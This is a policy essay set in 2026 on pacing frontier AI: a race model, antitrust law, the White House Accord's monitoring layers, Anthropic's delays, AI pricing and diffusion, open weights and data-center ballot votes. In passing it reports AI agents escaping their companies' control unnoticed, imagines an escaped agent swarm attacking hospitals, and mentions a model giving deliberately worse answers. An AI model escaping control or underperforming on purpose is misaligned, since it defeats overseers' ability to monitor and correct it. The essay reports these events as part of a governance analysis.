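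Yet both would do better if both paced themselves, because 50(1 − 2*q*) is less than 50 whenever there is any risk. If *q* = 0.1, both companies race, each expects 40 instead of 50, and they run a 20% risk of disaster. In this prisoner's dilemma, a company that slows down while the other races lowers its own expected payoff from 40 to 18.

Now suppose that outsiders who own no shares in the companies would lose 1,000 in a disaster. With *q* = 0.1 and both companies racing, the outsiders' expected loss is 200, twice the value of the whole market. The companies' threshold stays at 0.375 because they don't count this loss. If each racing company had to pay for the expected harm it adds, which is 1,000*q*, racing would be worthwhile only when *q* was below 30/1,080, or about 2.8%. The companies would have to pay in advance, because a disaster would leave them with no money for damages.

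The model leaves out a great deal. In it, outsiders gain nothing from faster AI, although someone with an incurable disease might gain more from speed than any shareholder. It treats pacing as perfectly safe and racing as a single yes-or-no choice. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so one can match the other's restraint or punish it for racing. There are more than two companies, and they disagree about *q*, which nobody can measure.

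Caution can also bring a benefit that the model omits. In what Amodei calls a "race to the top", a company with good safety practices attracts staff and customers, which pushes other companies to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Suppose this appeal let a company that paced itself alone keep 40 instead of 20, leaving the racer with 60. The threshold would fall from 0.375 to about 0.167. A good reputation therefore makes restraint easier, but companies would still be tempted to race when they perceive the risk as small.

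### Rivals, critics and the president

Sam Altman replied that he agreed and that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to admit outside evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" without committing his company to anything. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's essays, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Nvidia sells the chips for training runs, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

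Many critics saw a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers, who cannot afford heavy regulation.

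Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on what the rules limit. A limit on how fast any company may improve its models tends to keep the leader ahead, because rivals may not close the gap quickly. A ceiling on how capable a model may be stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Amodei's phrase about the rate of progress suggests a limit on speed, which gives the critics some support. However, his later proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up would not face them until it had become a serious competitor.

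The American Conservative also questioned the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reported that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The payment to Accenture is the more direct conflict of interest. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors have legal duties that evaluators of AI companies mostly do not yet have.

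President Trump rejected the slowdown outright. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), a column supporting him, argued that the slowdown would freeze competition and prop up a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI. It cited a Pew survey in which 67% of respondents did not trust the government to regulate AI and 60% did not trust the companies, and took this as support for open competition among companies that police themselves. The second figure counts against that conclusion, since self-policing requires people to trust the companies.

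### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement between the companies would solve the problem in the race model, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those that fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to make it legal.

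In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a professional society of engineers, which had argued that price competition among its members would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own schedules are therefore in a much better legal position than companies that agree to slow down together.

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

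Officials were more open to narrower forms of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and that the department was considering new guidance. He cited a 2014 statement by the department and the FTC that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That precedent would help OpenAI warn Google about a dangerous behaviour in its agents, but it does not clearly allow the two companies to agree on when to start their next training runs.

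In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about the question. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and that many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One respondent noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. No exemption appears to have followed by early December, and private plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination.

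A law could avoid most of this difficulty. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait before using a new model to build the next one, the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. The law would also bind a company that refused to cooperate.

### The White House Accord

Trump offered the companies a voluntary arrangement instead. On September 29 he and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump that day ordered the executive branch to adopt for AI in general. The document is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes its four layers of control:

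- The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and prevents them from gaining access they should not have.
- An internal team makes sure the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

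These measures address the failures of the summer, when companies did not notice that their agents had escaped. But no official can enforce the measures. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". President Biden had brokered similar voluntary commitments in 2023, before models had such abilities. Illinois, by contrast, will legally require audits from 2028.

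The accord does not set a pace either. A company could satisfy all four layers while training larger models as fast as it could buy chips. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards, which Crowell & Moring's lawyers think may raise antitrust concerns.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by February 1, 2027 if counted from the announcement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to the president and his chief of staff. The force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, which could let citizens give their views but not vote on decisions.

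Two of the group's leaders have already taken positions on questions it may have to consider. Ferguson has criticised the antitrust exemption, and Michael has defended the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. These positions don't disqualify them, but a report from this group is unlikely to recommend that the companies coordinate a slowdown.

### The delays of November

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its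 behaviour fits human intentions and values.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work, and that it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The staff moves may affect the pace for longer than the delay does, because those people will no longer be making models more capable.

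Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety researchers may use it. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. His other legislative proposals include risk assessments before training begins, tests by government or licensed outsiders who could block a model, and thresholds that a company may not cross without matching gains in safety.

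Fourteen days is a short wait compared with the one he wants to require of everyone. This is roughly what the race model predicts, since a company in that model will accept a long wait if its rivals must wait too, but only a short one on its own.

Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting misuse. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing updated models in the months after the first essay. The Bulgarian news site Actualno dates the latest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to November itself. Customers had just received new models, so they lost little at first.

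*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That is about $90 billion for a company worth about $1.3 trillion. Investors may have valued the lower risk of an accident, or judged a six-week pause too short to matter. One morning's trading cannot show which explanation is right, but it weakens the assumption that shareholders will always object to caution.

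Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. At the first limit, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argued for common standards partly because its September pause had hurt its competitive position. InfoCom adds that the company thinks society should decide the right limit, but leaves open how anyone would enforce it and what governments would do.

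OpenAI suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each successive piece of a test text, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one-eighth would score 8. The measure is easy to calculate and hard to dispute within one laboratory. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from letting a model reason step by step. A developer could therefore build more capable models without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.

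Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This fits Vinge's claim that others carry on when one developer holds back. It does not show that Google took over work its rivals had dropped, since Google might have released the same models anyway.

Other critics thought the companies were doing too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a ban because he believes AI can bring great benefits, that developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely,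 or why the company would notice in time if it could not.

### Who checked the pauses

Outsiders have checked the incidents more thoroughly than the pauses. METR investigated what OpenAI's agents did in July. OpenAI supplied the figures on how it redirected its computing power in August, and no outside body is known to have confirmed that the September pause covered everything the company said it covered. The public could see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on sale in October, but could not see whether OpenAI's researchers kept using it. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published perplexity scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify those either.

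Anthropic is better placed to prove its delay. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access there since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. With enough access, they could see whether a large pretraining run had started, and whether staff were using a new model for forbidden research during its first 14 days. A company could most easily break its promise in a run that evaluators may not inspect, and Thezvi writes that evaluators have received less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

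Even full access would not settle whether Anthropic slowed itself down, because the company measures the six weeks against its own earlier schedule, and projects of this size often slip for ordinary reasons. An evaluator could confirm that training did not start in November, but would need the company's internal plans and messages to judge whether it would otherwise have started then. A mandatory waiting period is easier to check because it runs from a recorded event, the end of training.

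### Whether slowing down helps China

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If Chinese developers kept their pace and every American laboratory lost six weeks, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The US would still be ahead after one such delay, but a delay every few months would eventually erase the lead.

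The extra year or two of safety work hoped for in the September essay is longer than the whole American lead, so the US could not gain that time by slowing down alone and still stay ahead. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic fears that without such measures, Chinese companies could overtake America using American computing power, and authoritarian governments could set the rules for AI.

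Slowing down may shrink the American lead by less than this arithmetic suggests. Where Chinese developers learn by copying American models, a US slowdown also leaves them less to copy. Thezvi doubts that China would push the frontier very far on its own after catching up. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which is hard to measure from outside.

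After President Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a continuing dialogue with Beijing and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Amodei welcomed both. If an escaped swarm of AI agents attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing could use the channel to learn that the attack was an accident before it retaliated, which would make war less likely.

The talks have done less to resolve the argument about pace. Neither government has announced a limit on training, and the hotline does not let either side inspect the other's data centres. Each country therefore still faces the choice in the race model, with no evaluators to confirm that the other is holding back. Trust is also low. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai found that the proposals in an earlier policy essay by Amodei overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests and political needs. Chinese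 officials who share that view may see a request from Anthropic to slow down as an attempt to keep China behind, because the company also wants to deny China chips.

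## How far market competition spreads AI

One argument against state-run AI, and against companies like OpenAI or Anthropic holding back models, is that competition for customers spreads the technology better than any plan could. Each company has to cut prices or improve its models to avoid losing business, so ordinary people soon get what only rich buyers could afford before. No government has offered the public a frontier model, so nobody can compare the market with a working state plan. But there is good evidence of how far competition has spread AI and who it hasn't reached.

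### How fast prices fall

AI developers charge businesses and programmers by the token. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a test. In November 2022, it cost $20 per million tokens to match the score on general knowledge questions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. By October 2024, a small Google model scored higher for $0.07, almost 300 times less. Depending on the test and the score, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was unsure that they would last.

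Newer models often use more tokens, so the price per token doesn't show the full cost of using them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test. For the most cost-effective models, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year from 2024 to 2025. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, and most of the rest to cheaper hardware and market forces. A well-funded public laboratory might have found some of the same algorithms, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to competition.

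Competition is easier to see in posted prices. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 of them and estimated that the price per token for models of equal ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The fall came from new models that offered more ability for similar money, while companies barely cut the prices of models already on sale. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini arrived. This price did not fall from January to July 2026.

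These estimates differ partly because they apply to different buyers. Epoch AI and Gundlach et al. track the cheapest way to reach a given score, which a careful buyer would choose. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. A company that never changes its model benefits very little from either price drop.

Chinese and American developers now charge almost the same for their cheapest models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.47 per million output tokens in September 2026, according to *Agent in a Bottle* (2026). In October OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50, according to *TSFLab* (2026).

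Many people use AI for free. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, most of whom used the free version. Soon afterwards OpenAI offered people in India a free year of a paid plan, and Google gave customers of Jio, a mobile operator, 18 months of its own paid plan for free. Competition for future customers gave millions of people access that no public programme has matched, though the companies can end these offers at any time.

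### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

Customers want finished tasks, and a task's cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. That cost can rise even as the price per token falls. Suppose a chatbot in 2024 answered a tax question in 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, which cost 2 cents. In 2026 an agent costs $2 per million tokens, but it uses 100,000 tokens to look up the rules, draft an answer and check it. The price per token has fallen by 80%, yet the answer now costs 20 cents, ten times as much. A customer who still wanted the 2,000-token answer could get it for less than half a cent.

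A model with expensive tokens can also be almost as cheap to use as one with cheap tokens. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific work, lists the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at about $1.19 per million input tokens and $4.17 per million output tokens. It cost $0.58 per task. A second model, priced at $10 and $50, scored higher and cost at most $0.69 per task because it used far fewer tokens.

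Gundlach and colleagues found that, although prices fell, the cost of running a typical benchmark stayed level or rose because developers had moved to larger models that reason for longer. Testing some models on a single set of programming problems now costs thousands of dollars.

The strongest models can be expensive even for one task. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests long engineering projects, GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2% and cost $234.63 per attempt, about the price of a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month. GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points lower, at 41.2%, but cost only $52.12. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score and cost $105.08. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $1.40 but scored only 12.4%.

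Researchers disagree about whether the cost of completing a task with AI is falling. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced that the price of AI was "falling 13x year over year". Zhu describes a 2026 estimate by Emberson and Roodman, also 13x a year, as measuring the cost of completing tasks. Zhu's own data do not establish that the cost per task has fallen at equal quality. But they cannot refute the estimate either, because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier and rely on token counts taken only once, in summer 2026.

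Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost per task has risen because models now take on longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a person would for tasks of a length at which the models succeed only half the time. A buyer who cannot easily recognise a failure must also pay someone to check the work.

On this evidence, competition makes existing abilities cheap much more reliably than it makes the newest ones affordable. The wait for a cheaper model can be short, since *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the budget models of mid-2026 matched the best models from the previous quarter on most tests of professional and agentic work. Waiting three months makes no difference to someone translating a letter, but a bank might lose a great deal if its attackers already have the newest model.

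### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period. The figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Those for the second quarter of 2026 come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition. "Global North" roughly means the richer countries, and "Global South" the poorer ones.

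| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft stresses that the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South is widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio has hardly changed, so use has grown at roughly the same rate in both groups. This is better than use growing much faster in the North, but the South is not catching up. At the pace of the second quarter, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present level.

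Price is only one of the obstacles to using AI. About 90% of people in the Global North use the internet, compared with 66% in the South. Among internet users, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI in early 2026, a much smaller difference. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection and digital skills. Lower AI prices don't help people who have no electricity, and AI companies have little reason to build power lines.

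Competition has done more to reduce language barriers. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and by more than a third in Thailand and Japan. Microsoft attributes this partly to better performance in local languages. Companies have a stronger commercial reason to improve their models' Japanese than to work on the languages of Malawi, where Microsoft found unusually low use even after allowing for income and internet access. Thailand's growth also started from a low base, and its share had reached only 13.4% by the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

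Countries that make leading AI models do not necessarily have high rates of AI use. In early 2026, the United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 70.1%. The US ranked 21st at 31.3%, and Microsoft put China at 16.4%.

The Chinese figure is doubtful. Microsoft relies mainly on data from Windows computers and its own products, which cover Apple devices only partially and China, Russia and Iran poorly, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* notes that official Chinese statistics show much higher use. It adds that Microsoft counts anyone who visits any of 19 AI tools even once as a user. A pupil who asked one question therefore counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day, so the figures probably understate how unequal use is.

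AI use varies as much between companies as between countries. In Eurostat's survey for 2025, about 55% of EU firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with about 17% of those with 10 to 49. A large firm can spread the cost of specialists and new software over more work. It can also negotiate a discount, so a small firm that pays the list price may be paying more per token than its biggest competitor. Zhu's index would not show this difference, because most contracts with large customers are secret and the index covers only posted prices.

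### Selected customers first

Customers cannot always buy access to the strongest AI abilities. In a staged release, a company gives a model to selected users before, or instead of, the general public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Anthropic released the model only to companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and repair flaws in their systems.

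The first partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic also admitted about 40 other organisations and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The public had to wait two months for Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities more tightly than the model as a whole. In September it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety rules. Selected organisations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

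OpenAI's approach restricts the public less, because chemists and translators can use the strong model, which refuses only hackers and security experts. But it depends on the refusals working, and the bypass that Amazon found in Fable 5 shows that refusals can fail. Keeping the whole model from the public, as Anthropic did in April, is safer but also denies it to people who would use it harmlessly.

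The safety argument for a head start is good, since an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. People outside the programme also benefit when the repaired software is shared. A clinic that has never heard of Glasswing becomes safer when Linux developers fix a flaw and the clinic installs the update. But if it installs the update late, it may be in more danger than before, because the published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

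When a bank repairs its private software, only the bank and its customers are safer. The companies selected for the programme also learn to use a powerful model months before their competitors. Some of them sell security products, so a small security firm outside the programme has to compete with them using a weaker model, however good its staff are.

The company that selects the users has its own interests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building powerful AI models. This restriction could stop a careless stranger from starting a dangerous project, but it could also slow Anthropic's competitors, and nobody outside the company can tell which reason mattered more.

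Staged release is easiest to defend when it is short and the selected users protect other people as well as themselves. If a company published its criteria for choosing users, set a date for wider release and let outsiders apply, staged release would keep most of its safety benefit, and the company would find it harder to use safety as an excuse to favour its best customers.

### Models anyone can download

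An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, cites a 2026 Mozilla report that puts the best of these models 4.4 months behind the best closed American ones. Many of the open models are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models.

This lag limits how long a staged release can protect anyone. If hacking ability followed the average lag, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview by about the end of August 2026. The lag for hacking may be longer, since models with similar scores on ordinary tests can differ widely on difficult tasks. Even so, defenders should expect a head start of months rather than years.

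Open weights give users control that no subscription offers. A business can adapt the model to its own work and keep its data in-house. Neither the developer nor a government can switch off a downloaded copy, as is also true of Switzerland's public model Apertus.

Running a large model is expensive, however. One with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even if each parameter takes only half a byte. A powerful graphics card for a home computer has 24 to 32 gigabytes. Smaller open models do fit on such a card, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best of these were a year or less behind the most advanced models.

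People without the hardware can pay someone else to run an open model, and in this part of the market competition works much as its defenders say. Because any hosting company can offer the same model, Gundlach and colleagues expect its price to stay close to the cost of the hardware. A customer who dislikes one host can move to another and keep the model, which is impossible with Claude or GPT.

The main objection to open weights is that they also give control to people who want to do harm. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and train the model further until it stops refusing, and the developer will not see what that person does with it.

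A developer also cannot take back a model once people have their own copies. Anthropic answered the June bypass with a new filter within three weeks. Moonshot could publish a safer version of Kimi, but it could not change the copies people already had. This matters because Kimi K2.7 was among the models that matched Fable 5's exploit in Anthropic's tests.

Defenders of open weights reply that restriction concentrates power. If only a few companies have the strongest models, they and the governments with authority over them decide who may defend a network, study a model's faults or start a competing business. Forethought's warning about a single AI project applies too, because outsiders with models almost as good are harder to dominate. In a related argument reported by Mint, analysts at PitchBook, a financial data company, say audits and complicated rules could keep out open-weight start-ups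 that cannot afford to comply.

Which argument is stronger depends on the ability. For translation, teaching and most programming, misuse does limited damage, and dependence on a few suppliers is the larger worry. Hacking is a closer case, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. Biological weapons are the clearest case for restriction, because an attacker might need to succeed only once, and giving everyone else the same model would not produce a vaccine in time.

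A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out, which is a good reason to test the model thoroughly first. Keeping it closed protects people only if its release would add something dangerous to what they can already download, and outside testers could check whether it would.

Such a rule would work only if it covered every developer near the frontier. An American or European ban would not stop a company in Beijing or Hangzhou from publishing its weights, and a single release would make the model available worldwide. Vinge's claim that others will do whatever one country forbids seems stronger for releasing weights than for training. The leading American companies may still affect when such releases happen, since a model that few people can use is harder for Chinese developers to copy.

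### Using AI and having a say in it

Customers have some power over AI companies. Anthropic planned to let Fable 5 subscribers spend only half of their usage credits on the model and to charge them extra beyond that. Subscribers complained, and the company extended their full access until July 12. Users who are still unhappy can switch to a competitor.

Customers mostly influence price and quality, and their influence depends on how much they spend. A company that pays $1 million a month for AI brings in as much revenue as 50,000 people who each pay $20. Someone who buys nothing has no such influence, even if AI takes their job. Switching suppliers also does little for customers who object to something all suppliers do, such as using AI to build more capable AI.

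AI companies often describe wide access as "democratization". Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, includes this among the popular stories about AI that need closer examination. He argues that what an AI system does results mainly from its designers' choices, and that society should govern it as it governs other tools. Some of his claims about what AI can do have not held up, but this argument has. Even when anyone can use a chatbot for free, the company that runs it decides which questions it will answer.

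Open weights let users change some of those decisions. A company in Nairobi can retrain a Chinese model to write better Swahili or to answer political questions that Beijing's rules discourage. But it has no say in the next model, because training a new model takes far more computing power than adapting an existing one. Google controls more of the world's AI computing power than any other company, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Moonshot can also decide to keep its next model closed, which would leave the Nairobi company with full control of a copy that grows more out of date every month.

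## The American votes on data centers in November 2026

Some Americans can vote on data centers proposed for their towns, though not on what OpenAI or Google trains next. Data centers are large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On November 3, 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided dozens of local ballot measures on data centers and sided with the industry on only one measure.

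### Why a building matters to the pace of AI

Training a larger model requires more chips, and the data centers that house them need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. Towns and counties usually decide what a company may build there. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* points out that the largest proposed data centers are meant for training AI models and running them for users, so limits on construction could restrict both.

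The industry measures a data center's size by the electrical power it draws. Many of the new local rules limit sites to 25 megawatts. If each AI chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site that size could hold about 17,000 chips, enough to train Switzerland's public model Apertus in roughly two weeks. A developer would need forty 25-megawatt sites to match a 1,000-megawatt campus, which could hold about 670,000 chips.

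### What voters decided

News reports gave different totals. According to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*, CNBC used an analysis by the elections site Ballotpedia to count 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and found that 40 went against the industry. The polling firm Redbud Consulting, which some reports misname "Rosebud", counted 45, of which 44 went against the industry. Its *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that it combined Ballotpedia's list with information from county election offices and local reporting, which probably accounts for the four extra measures. Ballotpedia's figure of 47, in McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026), covers the whole year up to November 13.

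It is not quite right that voters "approved 44 restrictions", as some reports put it. Redbud also counted a "no" to a question in the industry's favor as a vote to restrict. Nor did all ten states vote to ban data centers, as the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* claims. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), from a Cincinnati public radio station, gives the terms of each Ohio measure, and Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, describes many of the others. Leaving aside votes to remove officials, they fall into these groups:

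| Type of measure | Number in Ohio | Examples elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centers | 3 | One community each in California and Florida |
| Ban above a size limit | 8 | A ten-year Kansas ban on sites that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day |
| Moratorium (a temporary ban) | 0 | Communities in Illinois |
| Zoning or land use | 6 | Nevada voters refused to allow data centers in part of the Eldorado Valley |
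| Voter approval of large projects | 1 | A Wisconsin rule for developments above $450 million |
| Terms of a deal or tax break | 2 | – |
| Advisory question | 1 | New Jersey and Illinois |

Seven of Ohio's eight size limits are 25 megawatts, and Urbana's is 7.5. According to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a limit of around 25 megawatts roughly separates what the public considers a normal data center from huge "hyperscale" campuses. Critics say the number has no clear technical basis and is based on outdated figures for the average facility. For a frontier developer, such a limit amounts to a ban. If the size limits are counted as bans, Ohio voters passed 11 bans, with average support of about 73%.

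The one result in the industry's favor came from Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Its voters rejected a measure to require an independent review and a public hearing for large developments by 325 votes to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there, and the mayor denied that it was a referendum on data centers. *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*, in The Straits Times, reports that a councilman feared the company would detach its site from the town and take the tax revenue with it.

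On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with the industry, approving up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data center already under construction, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). That vote, too, was about the financing, not whether the company could build.

### How one measure worked

In Trenton, a city in southwest Ohio, residents formed a group called Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance, or WATER, to oppose two data centers. They collected enough signatures to put Issue 17 on the ballot. Issue 17 was a proposal to amend the city's charter, its local constitution, to ban data centers larger than 25 megawatts.

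Trenton had said that the data centers would bring residents a year without its general fund property tax, a 30% discount on YMCA memberships and millions of dollars for schools. A group with money from the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Prologis, the developer of one of the two projects, canvassed residents and ran advertisements against the ban. About 80% of voters still supported the ban, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026).

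Amazon had planned a 1,000-megawatt data center on land that Trenton wanted to annex. The amendment blocks that plan. But the charter applies only inside the city, so Amazon could still seek permission from whichever authority governs the land now.

Prologis had already begun preparing the site for a 250-megawatt data center in the city. Whether it can finish depends on whether it has "vested rights", which let a developer continue under the rules that applied before a new restriction. WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* quotes a lawyer for the campaign who doubts that site work is enough to earn those rights. Ohio's courts have not settled when a developer acquires them for a project of this size. Prologis says the vote does not affect its plans.

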